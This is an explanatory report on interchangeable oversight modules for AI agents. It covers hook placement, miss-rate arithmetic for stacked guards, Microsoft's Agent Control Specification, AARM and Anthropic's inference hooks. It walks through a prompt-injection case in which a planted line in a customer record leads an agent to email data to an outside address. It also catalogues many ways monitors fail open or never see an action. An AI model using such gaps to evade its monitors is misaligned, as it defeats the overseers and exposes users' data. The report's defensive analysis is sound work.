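# Interchangeable Third-Party Oversight Modules for AI Agents

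## What a swappable oversight module is, and two predictions about having many

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to search the web, read customer records, edit files, send email or move money. The model only produces text. A program called the agent framework gives the model context, reads its output, carries out any tool calls and returns the results to the model, repeating these steps until the task is done. The organisation that runs the agent is its deployer.

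An oversight module is a component that inspects what an agent reads or does and can allow it, block it or report it. Developers also call them guardrails, monitors or policy engines. Some are lists of forbidden tools, and others are guard models, which are language models trained to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. A deployer can write a module, use the one that comes with the framework, or buy one from an outside company, called an oversight vendor. A module is swappable when the framework calls every module in the same way, so the deployer can switch vendors without changing the agent's code.

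Having many modules to choose from may or may not make agents safer. Different products may catch different problems, in which case choice helps. Or buyers may drift towards whichever product is cheapest and flags the least. Much depends on where a module is placed and what information it receives there.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer-support agent has two tools, one that fetches customer records and one that sends email. A user asks it to email a customer her order history. But someone has planted an instruction in the customer's record for any AI that reads it to also send the history to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

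A defined point at which the framework calls outside code is a hook. Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source framework, has five that matter here, according to its documentation page, Strands Agents' *Interventions*:

1. Before the run starts, a module can inspect the user's request and refuse it. Here the request is innocent.
2. Before each model call, a module can inspect the context about to go to the model. By the second round this includes the customer's record, planted line and all.
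3. After each model response, a module can inspect what the model wrote. If the attack worked, that is now a request to send an email to the wrong address. Nothing has left the building yet, and the module can send the model back to try again.
4. Before each tool call, a module receives the tool's name and arguments. It can block the call, rewrite it, return it with feedback or pause it for a person's approval.
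5. After each tool call, a module can change the result before the model reads it. The email has gone.

The hook before the tool call is the last point where a module can prevent the harm. In Strands, a denial issued after the call only produces a warning. But when the agent fetched the record one round earlier, a module at the hook after that call could have removed the planted line. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* recommends this for tools that bring in outside content, such as web search.

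Not every agent has such a hook. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) observe in *AEGIS* that most agent software passes tool calls straight to execution, with no control point that works across frameworks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that when a company rents an agent as a service, the provider may expose only logs. A module can then raise an alarm about the email but cannot stop it.

What a module can judge depends on the data the framework passes to it, as well as on its position. For example, before a tool call, AWS's sample code sends each text argument to the guardrail separately and skips arguments that are not text. A guardrail set up this way could spot a social security number in an email body, but it would not notice that a refund was for 5,000 dollars when the user had asked for 50, because it never receives the amount. More generally, a message can pass every content filter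 and still set off a harmful action. *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* (2026) distinguishes content filters, which judge text, from action gates, which judge whether this agent should make this call now.

Frameworks also limit where checks run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that, in the company's agent toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks run only on the function tools to which the developer attached them. A deployer can save time by running an input check in parallel with the agent, but the agent may then start work before the check flags a problem. Wherever the hook is placed, a module checks only the actions that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that an agent's code may open a network connection by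 another route, and that adding more checks at the same hook does not prevent this.

### What makes a module replaceable

The interface between framework and module can be very small. In DeerFlow, an open-source agent framework, the host (the software that calls the module and carries out its answer) sends a request containing the tool's name and arguments and gets back a verdict of allow or deny. The deployer names the module in one line of a configuration file, so changing vendor means changing that line. NVIDIA's guardrail software similarly plugs into LangChain, a popular framework from another company. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes checks that run before and after every model call, and LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six hooks that any such product may use.

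A small contract can easily leave out information the module needs. Users of the VoltAgent framework had asked for a hook that would let an outside product authorise tool calls. *feat(core): add GuardrailProvider interface for pluggable guardrail implementations* (The-Nexus-Guard, 2026) proposed an interface that passed plain text to the module. A reviewer pointed out that the module would never get the tool's name or arguments, so it could not block one shell command and permit another. The project closed the proposal in April 2026 without merging it.

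The contract also has to cover what happens when a module crashes, times out or returns nonsense. A host that gets no valid verdict fails open if it lets the action proceed, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Strands makes this a setting for each module, with a third option of aborting the whole run. OpenAI advises failing closed in cybersecurity work. Shipped products differ in their defaults.

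Whether a host fails open or closed determines which kind of error an outage adds. Suppose a module misses 10% of harmful actions, wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, and is unavailable 1% of the time. If the host allows all actions during outages (fails open), the miss rate rises to 10.9%. If it blocks them all (fails closed), the rate of wrongful blocks rises to about 3%. These increases are small if outages are random, but if an attacker can cause an outage, a host that fails open will miss every harmful action during it.

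Failing open can also happen by accident. In an early version of the VoltAgent proposal, a verdict of "modify" that arrived without replacement text counted as "allow". An automated reviewer flagged the error, and The-Nexus-Guard changed the code so that it blocks in that case.

### Swapping, stacking and spreading

Three different arrangements go under the name of choice, and arguments about modules often slide between them.

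Swapping means that one deployer replaces module A with module B. Only one module is active at a time, so the agent has only the protection that module provides.

Stacking means one deployer runs A and B on the same action, usually so that either can block it. In Strands, the modules run in the order the deployer registered them, and one denial ends the check.

Spreading is many deployers each using a different module. It is a property of the market, and no single deployer decides on it.

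The usual case for having many modules draws on all of these. The Nexus Guard makes the commercial part of that case in *VoltAgent Just Asked Us to Build Their Guardrail Provider Interface*. It argues that each guardrail product is a silo, and that a common interface would let users change supplier without rewriting their agents, much as database drivers let applications change databases. The Nexus Guard has a commercial interest here, since it builds a product that would plug into such an interface, but its complaint about lock-in is reasonable. Being able to switch should also make vendors compete, which would lower miss rates if buyers can tell good modules from bad ones.

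The other two arguments are for using several modules, and a deployer who only swaps one module for another gets neither benefit. Modules built in different ways should have different blind spots, which helps a deployer who stacks them. A market with ten vendors should also not fail all at once when someone finds a flaw in one product, which is a reason to spread use across vendors.

### How much a second module buys

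Let module 1 miss a share p1 of harmful actions and module 2 a share p2, and suppose the host blocks an action if either objects. Harm gets through only when both miss. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since a 0-or-1 score with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), this gives

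joint miss rate = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

where r is the correlation between the two modules' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to state when stacking pays. If r is 0, the modules err independently and the miss rates simply multiply. A positive r means correlated failure: the modules miss the same cases more often than chance would produce.

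If two modules each miss 10% of harmful actions, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Independent errors would therefore leave 1% of harmful actions unblocked, while errors correlated at r = 0.5 would leave 5.5%. At that correlation, the second module still catches 45% of the harmful actions the first one misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed |
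|---|---|
| One module that misses 10% | 10% |
| Two 10% modules, r = 0 | 1% |
| Two 10% modules, r = 0.5 | 5.5% |
| A 10% module plus a 30% module, r = 0.5 | 9.9% |
| Two 30% modules, r = 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Swap to one module that misses 30% | 30% |

If a deployer replaces a single 10% module with one that misses 30%, perhaps because it is cheaper, misses triple. More than five times as much harm then gets through as with a stack of two 10% modules at r = 0.5. The interface does not prevent this swap, which is as easy as switching to a better module.

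In the 30% rows, two lenient modules in a stack do worse than one 10% module unless r is below about 0.05, which is close to complete independence. So the quality of the modules people buy can easily matter more than how many they run.

Alotaibi and Ahmed have measured r for safeguards, with discouraging results. Research on general-purpose language models gives some reason to expect the same of oversight modules, many of which are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (That figure is not an r and can't be converted into one.) Errors were more alike between models that shared a provider or base architecture, and two module vendors may well have tuned the same base model. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.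 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as capability rose. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put the correlation between models' errors at 0.77. Forecasting errors are not missed attacks, but if the misses of two modules were that correlated, and each module missed 10% of attacks, both would miss the same 7.9%.

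Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the formula holds for two modules that judge the same input in parallel. In a real stack, one module may rewrite an email before the next one inspects it, so the inputs differ. They also note that r cannot reach 1 when the miss rates are unequal. With miss rates of 10% and 30%, r can be at most about 0.51. At that value, the weaker module misses everything the stronger one misses and adds nothing, which is why the mixed stack in the table still has a miss rate of 9.9%.

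*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that, for any given information about an action, there is a lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks at each miss rate, and no combination of modules reading that same information can beat it. Actual modules may fall well short of this limit, so adding a second one can still help. Once modules are close to the limit, another that reads the same text can add little, but one that receives new information, such as who authorised the payment, may add a lot.

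### What a second module costs

Stacking modules can also increase wrongful blocks. If each of two modules wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, the pair blocks between 2% and 4% of them, by the bounds in Ray's paper. The figure is 2% if both modules always block the same harmless actions, 4% if they never do, and 3.96% if their errors are independent. Differences between the modules' errors therefore reduce missed attacks but increase wrongful blocks. A deployer would want two modules that miss different attacks and wrongly block the same harmless actions, but nobody sells modules on that basis.

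Because agents make many calls per task, even a low error rate per call can interrupt a large share of tasks. If errors occur independently on each call, a 2% rate interrupts about a third of harmless twenty-call tasks, and a 4% rate interrupts a little over half.

An interruption doesn't always make the task fail, since the agent can often try another way. Task success depends on how a module refuses calls as well as how often. *LEANGUARD* (2026) measured a task success rate of 72.7% with no guard and 68.9% when the guard only refused calls. When the guard also gave feedback, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate with no guard.

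Other results are less favourable. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two checkers, which blocked 7.1% and 32.2% of the calls they checked. In 8.1% of harmless episodes, the stricter checker blocked a properly authorised call and never later allowed it. All but one of these 101 episodes failed. The milder checker had no such episodes. *AgentGuard* (2026), a guard for coding agents, blocked work it should have allowed in 19.3% of runs, although it raised the share of tasks completed both fully and safely from 21.7% to 35.0%.

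Wrongful blocks also often stop harmless uses of sensitive tools, which are presumably the tools many deployers wanted an agent for. Such uses made up 43.6% of the false alarms that *StepGuard* (2026) raised on test sets.

Ray's experiment comes closest to the decision that a buyer faces. He ran one agent through 949 test episodes with no guard and then with each of two guard models:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
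|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 4.7% | none | 25.4% |
| Lighter guard | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Stricter guard | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter guard nearly eliminated successful attacks but reduced the deployer's completed tasks by more than a quarter. The lighter guard had almost no effect on completed tasks, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, the lighter guard stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running, because a blocked agent goes on to do something else. Miss rates measured on single actions, including all those in the formula, don't account for what the agent does after it is blocked.

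A deployer notices wrongful blocks every day, through failed tasks and complaints, but may never learn of a missed attack. If the deployer has to cut from two modules to one, it will therefore probably drop the stricter one, and its records will still show that the agent has an oversight module.

### Many deployers, one check each

Spreading deployers across several products works differently. If 100 deployers all use the same product, and it misses 10% of attacks, then one attack in ten gets past all of them and the rest get past none. If ten products with the same miss rate serve ten deployers each, and their misses are independent, an attack still gets past ten deployers on average. But the chance that it gets past all 100 falls from one in ten to one in ten billion.

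The chance that the attack gets past at least one module rises from 10% to 65%. An attacker who will accept any victim therefore prefers the mixed market, while one who wants to hit everyone at once, for instance with a worm, prefers the uniform market. Whether using a variety of modules is worthwhile depends on how much worse 100 simultaneous failures are than ten separate groups of ten. For systems that many people depend on, they are probably much worse.

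This doesn't help an individual deployer, who still has one check that misses 10%. Correlation between products also reduces the benefit, as it does in a stack. If eight of the ten vendors had built on the same guard model, there would be closer to three independent products than ten.

### The two predictions

The case against having many modules starts with the fact that few buyers can test one properly, because that means attacking it. They can't rely on published results either, because researchers evaluate guardrails inconsistently (Wang and colleagues, 2026, cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed). But they can judge price, speed, the number of complaints and the sales demonstration. *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* observes that content filters are easy to demonstrate and produce "outputs that look like security", while most deployments have nothing that checks the action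 itself.

Suppose a regulator, an insurer or a large customer requires only that every agent have third-party oversight. Any module would meet that requirement. A vendor whose product blocks very little would have an advantage, because its customers would get the same certificate with less trouble. The same concern applies to any inspector whom the inspected party chooses and pays.

There are two predictions about a market with many interchangeable modules. The diversity prediction is that agents become safer because modules miss different things and deployers combine them, or at least do not all depend on the same one. This requires a low r between products on shared inputs, and deployers who either combine modules or are spread across different ones. The weakest-choice prediction is that agents become less safe because competition leads buyers to the most lenient or cheapest module that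 meets the formal requirement. This requires buyers who cannot observe miss rates but do notice wrongful blocks and can switch easily.

A common interface makes switching easy in both cases. The two predictions are also compatible, since a market could offer several excellent and dissimilar modules that hardly anyone buys. Running rival modules on the same attacks would test the claim about diversity. The weakest-choice claim is about deployers' behaviour, so testing it would require knowing which modules they had before they switched, which they have now, and how much each module misses.

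## Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, one contract for many frameworks

Microsoft has published a common interface of this kind, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), so that a company can write its rules for agents once and apply them in every framework it uses.

A company might run one agent on LangChain, another on CrewAI and a third on OpenAI's toolkit. Each framework has its own hooks, so developers must write a rule such as "never email customer data outside the company" three times. A security team then has no single place to check that the three versions agree. Microsoft reports that its customers were compensating with classifiers and custom checks throughout their code.

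The other places to put a rule have problems too. A rule in the agent's prompt is easy to move, but the model may not follow it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a small internal test in which more than a quarter of attacks succeeded when the agent was protected only by prompt instructions. Content classifiers often check only text. General-purpose policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent with its rule language Rego, evaluate structured queries reliably. But they have no model of an agent's loop, so someone still has to decide when to query the engine, what to send and what to do with the result. ACS standardises those decisions and leaves the rules to the policy engine.

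### Versions and adoption

ACS is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that also covers agent identity, sandboxing and audit. Microsoft released the toolkit on 2 April 2026 with *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. ACS followed on 2 June, according to Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*. Six days earlier, the security start-up Zenity had launched an Agent Control Standard, which has the same initials and much the same purpose.

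Microsoft's specification, ACS, is still unfinished. It is planned as the policy layer of version 5.0 of Microsoft's toolkit, but the latest version listed in Microsoft's *Releases* is 4.1.0, from 9 June 2026. The package for that layer, Microsoft's *agt-policies*, has an alpha version number. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* warns that details may change before general release.

The launch version of the specification had four verdicts and handled redaction as a side effect of a verdict. The copy inside the toolkit has a fifth verdict for redaction and no side effects, so a policy that redacts text may need rewriting when it moves between them. Both are numbered 0.3.1-beta, so developers can't tell them apart by version number.

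Eleven companies endorse ACS on Microsoft's site, including CrewAI, IBM and KPMG. Aviatrix and KPMG mention joining a private preview, but none of the eleven says how many agents run under it. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, found no production deployments cited for the toolkit and advised waiting for stable packages.

Some oversight vendors have built support for ACS. Geordie lets customers write policies in its own product and export them in ACS formats. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* turns a policy file into firewall rules outside the agent, which apply even if the agent ignores its own policy. But a firewall mostly filters by where a connection is going, so it could cut an agent off from the email tool but can't easily check who an email is for.

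### What the host sends and what comes back

ACS defines eight interception points. Five match the Strands hooks described earlier: on the user's input, before and after each model call, and before and after each tool call. The other three are at the start of a session, on the final answer and at the end of the session.

At each point the host sends ACS a snapshot, which is a record of whatever the host knows about the session. ACS turns it into a standard policy input with five parts:

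- **Interception point:** where in the loop the check is happening.
- **Policy target:** the thing to judge, such as a tool's arguments.
- **Snapshot:** the wider context, which may include the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals.
- **Annotations:** evidence from classifiers, language models acting as judges, or outside services.
- **Tool:** the tool's name, security labels and clearance level.

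The easiest way for an oversight vendor to work with ACS is to supply annotations. The deployer names the vendor's classifier in the manifest, a configuration file. The host invokes the classifier, and ACS adds the result to the policy input. The policy then determines the outcome, for example by denying any call with an injection score above 0.8.

This arrangement lets the deployer choose how strict to be, but swapping classifiers could make an unchanged policy much stricter or much more lenient. A score of 0.8 from one vendor's classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another's, and ACS passes scores on without adjusting them. A vendor can avoid this problem by supplying the whole decision, since ACS also accepts custom policies that run outside its own engine.

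The four original verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. "Warn" lets the action proceed and records a warning. "Escalate" sends the action for approval, and the host must block it if there is nobody to ask. The toolkit's fifth verdict, transform, replaces the target with an altered version, such as a tool result without the customer's card number.

### The email agent, from manifest to denial

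Microsoft's worked example is an agent that must not send email outside the company. The manifest attaches one Rego policy to the point before each tool call. It also gives the location of the tool's name and arguments in the snapshot, and lists a tool, `send_email`, with the clearance "internal". A forbidden email then goes through these steps:

1. The model asks to email an outside address. The host pauses before running the tool.
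2. The host sends ACS a snapshot containing the tool's name and its arguments, including the recipient in a field called `to`.
3. ACS finds the policy for this point, makes the arguments the policy target and looks up the tool's clearance. The manifest names no classifiers, so there is no evidence to collect.
4. The Rego policy reads the recipient, finds that it is external and returns a denial.
5. ACS passes the verdict to the host in standard form, and the host must block the call.

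Microsoft runs the example from a Python program and a Node.js program and gets the same denial. This is expected because both programs load the same compiled engine. The example usefully shows that the engine works from two programming languages, but both programs send it identical snapshots.

Real agents will differ more. One email tool may have a field called `recipients` where another has `to`, and many also have `cc`. A policy that checks only `to` and allows anything it has no rule against would let through an email with an outside address in `recipients` or `cc`.

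### How modules combine

Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) contains the toolkit's rules for combining modules. An adapter is the code that connects one framework's hooks to the toolkit, and the contract covers adapters for ten frameworks. It is still a draft, although Microsoft published it with a toolkit release in May 2026.

The contract's swappable module is an interceptor, which is any code that takes a tool call and returns yes or no, with an optional reason and optional rewritten arguments. The same interceptor is supposed to work with every adapter. If the deployer chains several, all must allow the call. As in Strands, they run in the order the deployer added them, and the first denial ends the chain.

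The order of the modules doesn't change which calls get through, as long as each module judges the call independently. But it does affect what the deployer can learn, because when the first module blocks a call, the second never receives it, and the logs can't show whether the second would have blocked it too. To find out whether two products miss the same problems, or whether one is redundant, a deployer has to run both on every call.

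The chain may also lose changes that modules make to a call. When every module allows a call, the contract has the chain return a plain "allowed", with no mention of rewritten arguments. If the contract is read literally, a module could remove a social security number from an email and allow the rest, and the host would still send the original email. An implementation may well handle this better, but the contract does not require it to.

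ACS itself combines evidence differently. Each interception point has one policy, and several classifiers can feed it, so whoever writes the policy chooses the rule. It could deny a call if either of two classifiers objects, or only if both do. If each has the error rates used earlier, 10% for misses and 2% for wrongful blocks, and the errors are independent, the two rules compare like this:

| Rule | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
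|---|---|---|
| Block if either objects | 1% | about 4% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 0.04% |

A deployer that wanted fewer complaints could move from the first row to the second by changing one line of the policy. It would then miss nearly twice as many harmful actions as it would with one classifier, but it would still be paying for two and could tell an auditor that it uses two.

### Failures, defaults and pinned policies

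The adapter contract requires adapters to fail closed if the policy engine crashes, and to deny further calls once the agent exceeds its time or call limit. Event listeners, which receive notice of checks and violations, are an exception. If one crashes, the toolkit logs the error and continues. A module that only sends alerts can therefore stop working without stopping the agent.

Failing closed also does not help when a module was never installed. If the deployer has not connected an external policy engine, the contract treats that check as passed. The default list of allowed tools is empty, which permits every tool. The default policy also blocks no text patterns and requires no human approval. Its main limits are ten tool calls and five minutes, within which an agent could still email a customer database to an outsider.

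The empty list could also cause errors when policies are compared. The contract's test for whether one policy is stricter than another counts fewer allowed tools as stricter. A program that simply counted the entries would rank an empty list, which permits everything, as stricter than a list with one tool. Under the contract, adapters should also warn about contradictory settings, but the cases it lists don't include an empty tool list.

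With policy pinning, the toolkit copies the current policy when a session starts and uses that copy until the session ends. An attacker who alters the policy can't weaken sessions already running. The security team can't tighten them either, so after discovering an attack it may have to shut those sessions down.

### What each adapter can check

Whether a policy works the same way everywhere depends on the hooks available. The contract lists these checks for the hooks it recommends:

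| Framework | Before a tool runs | After a tool runs | Around model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | yes | yes | yes |
| LangChain | yes | none listed | yes |
| Semantic Kernel | yes | yes | none listed |
| Google ADK | yes | yes | none listed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | tool name only | yes | none listed |
| AutoGen | yes, if it recognises the tool call | agent responses | none listed |
| PydanticAI | yes | none listed | none listed |
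| Anthropic API | none listed | none listed | yes |
| smolagents | no | after each step | none listed |

The tenth adapter, for OpenAI Assistants, wraps the whole assistant, and the contract does not list its checks separately. The table shows only what the adapters use, and a framework may offer more. Only CrewAI has an entry in every column, but its hooks apply to every group of agents in a running program. The contract advises keeping only one set of these hooks active at a time, which makes it awkward to use different oversight vendors for two agents in one program.

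On CrewAI or LangChain, the adapter can enforce the email rule by inspecting the recipient and stopping the email. On OpenAI's toolkit, the recommended hook checks only the tool's name, so it can block all email but not just email to a particular recipient. To enforce the rule there, the deployer would have to wrap the email tool in a separate guard.

AutoGen's adapter has to recognise when a message between agents is a tool call. If the part of AutoGen that defines tool calls is not available, the adapter skips its tool checks and only scans the text. This is a form of failing open, and the fail-closed rule doesn't apply because no check has crashed.

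On smolagents, the check runs after each step, when an action such as sending an email has already happened. An older method wraps each tool, so it can act before the tool runs. The contract still supports this method for now but deprecates it in favor of the check that runs after each step.

Adapters can also handle denials and approval requests differently. AutoGen's adapter silently drops a forbidden message, while others raise an error describing what went wrong. LEANGUARD's results suggest that this kind of feedback may help an agent finish its task. If a policy requires human approval, the default is to deny every call, but PydanticAI's adapter can ask a person instead. The same policy can therefore prevent an agent from working on one framework but only slow it down on another.

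Conformance tests do not remove these differences. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* counts 992 such tests for the toolkit, 152 of them for the adapter contract. They check, for example, whether an adapter denies calls past the limit and whether a chain stops at the first denial. The mandatory requirements specify the order and results of a "pre-execution" check but do not explicitly require the framework to run it before the tool. An adapter could apparently pass every test and still check emails after sending them.

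### Does the same policy give the same protection?

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* promises identical verdicts only if the manifest, the snapshot, the operating mode and the outputs of any classifiers are the same. The host builds the snapshot and runs the code that calls the classifiers. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so the host must also supply any information about earlier events that a policy needs.

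In arguing for ACS, Microsoft points out that an agent may safely post a meeting summary to Slack, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Suppose two companies use the same manifest, with a policy that denies Slack posts after an agent has read confidential material. The first company's host labels the document when the agent opens it and includes the label in the next snapshot. The second company's host doesn't track labels and sends an empty list of labels. ACS therefore denies the post at the first company and allows it at the second.

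The fail-closed rule doesn't apply in either case because nothing has failed. A careful policy author could deny any call whose snapshot lacks the list of labels, but an empty list could mean either that the host checked and found nothing or that it never checked.

The portability claim is fairly strong for rules about a single tool call, provided the tools use the same names and fields and the adapter checks each call in time. It is weak for rules about what an agent did earlier, the ones Microsoft says ordinary access control cannot express.

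One remedy would be to standardise the host's duties as well as the message format. IETF's *External Verifier Contract* (2026), an individual draft proposal, does this on a small scale. It places testable obligations on both the host and the outside verifier, and two sample hosts already implement it. Products would also have to adopt a shared format, but Anthropic's inference hooks and Microsoft's own Copilot Studio each use their own format to send messages to outside security products.

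### AARM and agentgateway

The February 2026 specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM; Errico, 2026) lists nine requirements for the whole oversight system, six of them mandatory, and leaves the software to others. The system must intercept every action before it happens. It must also track the agent's task and previous actions, so a policy that judges each action in isolation does not qualify.

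ACS alone can't meet that requirement because it has no memory. A host could meet it by keeping a full history and including it in every snapshot. The two specifications therefore complement each other more than they compete, and a buyer could reasonably ask for both.

The adapter contract and AARM differ more in the proof they require. The adapter contract calls for conformance tests. AARM requires a company to run its system in production and submit evidence to a working group for review. It also requires a tamper-evident record of each decision, tied to the agent's identity. Claw Times reported 40 "conformant and aligned" companies in spring 2026, but that phrase doesn't make clear how many had passed a review.

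With agentgateway, an open-source network proxy, such a system can run outside the agent. In *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, Posta (2026) connects the proxy to Microsoft's toolkit, which he describes as an implementation of AARM, although Microsoft's launch announcement does not mention AARM. He uses a gateway because, he argues, the component that enforces the rules should not run inside the agent, which is an untrusted place.

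The gateway covers four of the eight ACS points, those before and after model calls and tool calls. The other four need code inside the agent. The gateway inspects tool calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If a tool is a function inside the agent's own program, calls to it never reach the gateway.

Agentgateway combines modules much as the toolkit does, stopping at the first rejection. It fails closed by default, though a deployer can set it to fail open. Unlike the toolkit's chain, it explicitly passes one module's changes to the next, so redactions are preserved.

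The possible answers do not line up, however. Futurum Group lists three for Zenity's rival standard, which makes four vocabularies:

| Effect | ACS in Microsoft's toolkit | AARM | Agentgateway | Zenity's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | allow | allow | pass | allow |
| Proceed with a warning | warn | – | – | – |
| Proceed with changes | transform | modify | mutated | modify |
| Block | deny | deny | reject | deny |
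| Ask for approval | escalate | step up | – | – |
| Wait for more context | – | defer | – | – |

Simple answers translate easily, but if ACS returns "escalate" behind agentgateway, the software connecting them must either reject the call or hold it until someone responds. A developer in a hurry will probably make the software reject it, and the deployer will get a wrongful block where the policy specified a second opinion. A "warn" has to become a "pass", and nobody will see the warning unless the developer sends it by another route.

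## Anthropic's inference hooks and Copilot Studio's external threat detection

Some companies that make agents, including Anthropic and Microsoft, also run the host themselves. They decide at which points a customer's chosen vendor can check the agent, what data the vendor receives and how long it has to answer. Anthropic's inference hooks cover the Claude apps that a company's staff use, including the coding agent Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. These hooks run on Anthropic's servers and cover all these apps at once, while Claude Code also has separate hooks that customers can set up on the user's own computer. Microsoft's external threat detection covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio.

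### A request through inference hooks

Anthropic launched inference hooks in beta on 5 August 2026 for customers on its Claude Enterprise plan. The announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), presents them mainly as a way to stop confidential data from reaching Claude. It says customers can connect servers from vendors including Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler. Anthropic's *Release notes* list the hooks again on 5 November, among new Enterprise features, several of which are in beta. The current documentation doesn't label the hooks as beta, so they probably became generally available in November.

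Suppose an employee asks Claude to email a customer her order history, and the customer's record contains the planted instruction from the earlier example. According to the documentation's overview, Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, and its guide for vendors, Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, the request goes through these steps:

1. Before Claude reads the request, Anthropic sends the vendor's server the conversation so far, with the employee's identity, the app and the model. It signs the message using a secret that the company has given the vendor. The vendor recomputes the signature to confirm that Anthropic sent the message and that nobody altered it, and should reject any message more than five minutes old.
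2. The request is innocent, so the server replies `{"action": "allow"}` and Claude starts work.
3. Claude asks to fetch the customer's record. Anthropic describes this tool call to the server, which allows it.
4. The record comes back with the planted instruction in it. Before Claude reads the record, Anthropic sends the conversation again with the record included, and a good module could deny the request here.
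5. If the module misses the instruction and the attack works, Claude asks to send the history to the outside address. Anthropic sends this call to the server too, which can still deny it before the email leaves.
6. Claude tells the employee that it has finished. The vendor does not check this message.

The checks on tool calls, in steps 3 and 5, depend on a setting that is on by default in new configurations. They are also recent; the beta had only the check before each model call when Levi (2026) reviewed it for a security company in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*. He considered step 4 the most interesting part of the design because many older products inspect what the user types but not what the agent's tools return.

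The server gives one verdict for all the tool calls in a response, so it can't allow an email to a customer while denying one to an attacker. A denial also ends the response and shows the employee an error, with a reason from the vendor of up to 500 characters. Strands can return feedback to the agent so that it tries another approach, but here the employee has to work out what to do next.

The denied text stays in the conversation, and Anthropic sends the whole conversation again with each new message, so a server that scans all of it will deny every later message too. In the chat app, the employee can edit the blocked message or start a new chat. In Cowork, if the text is in a file or an earlier message, the employee must begin a new task. A single mistaken block can therefore end a long piece of work, which gives a deployer one more reason to prefer a lenient vendor.

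### What the vendor never receives

Anthropic sends the conversation as the employee sees it. That leaves out several things a module might need:

- Final responses. The vendor receives one only if the conversation continues, by which time the employee has read it.
- System prompts, tool definitions and Claude's hidden reasoning.
- Images and raw files. The vendor gets any text that Anthropic can extract from an attachment, but a screenshot of a customer database passes unread.
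- Calls to some built-in tools, such as those that read the employee's past chats and saved memory. These turn up in the next message to the vendor, if there is one.
- Model calls inside some features that Anthropic runs itself, including hosted code review and security scans.

The hooks also don't cover Claude when a company uses it through the API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A company that builds its own support agent on Claude would need another kind of module.

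Claude reads a description of each tool before deciding how to use it, and an attacker who controls a tool can put instructions in that description. Because the vendor doesn't receive tool definitions, it would see only the calls that followed. Tool names don't help much, since whoever defines a tool chooses its name, and Anthropic warns vendors not to base trust on it.

A check can also have no effect because the vendor misread the protocol. Anthropic counts anything except a well-formed verdict as a failure, so a server that answers with a web error such as "403 Forbidden" has not denied the request. Anthropic plans to add new kinds of message and tells vendors to answer "allow" to any kind they don't recognise. A vendor that follows this advice but has written checks only for prompts will approve every tool call unread, even though the customer's settings page shows that tool-call validation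 is on.

### Settings that let requests through

When an administrator first saves a configuration, the time limit is five seconds and the host fails open. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the administrator can set the limit anywhere from one millisecond to ten seconds and can choose "Block the request" instead of failing open. Anthropic shows that choice again in a dialog box before enforcement starts.

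Several other settings reduce what the vendor can block. In shadow mode, the server receives live requests and returns verdicts, but Anthropic enforces none of them. This lets a company count how many harmless requests the vendor would have blocked, without interrupting anyone's work.

Sampling sends the vendor only a set percentage of requests. The rest go ahead uninspected, even at a company that has chosen to block requests when the vendor fails. If Anthropic sends 20% of requests to a module that misses 10% of the harmful ones it receives, 82% of harmful requests get through. Anthropic makes the random choice once per conversation turn, so in the email example the vendor gets either every check in the turn or none.

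Role exclusions exempt groups of staff from inspection. An organisation can instead inspect only selected roles, for instance during a trial, but the hooks then skip the organisation's owners and any Claude conversations in Slack.

If the vendor's server keeps failing, the circuit breaker automatically cuts off contact with it, and Anthropic applies the company's failure setting to every request the server would have inspected. After ten minutes, Anthropic starts testing the server, at most about once a minute, and resumes enforcement when it gets a valid verdict. If an administrator changes any hook setting in the meantime, the tests stop and someone has to turn enforcement back on by hand.

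When a company fails open, the log normally records each request that passed because the vendor gave no verdict. While the breaker is tripped, the log records only the trip itself. An investigator could see that inspection had stopped, but would have to look elsewhere to find out which requests went through.

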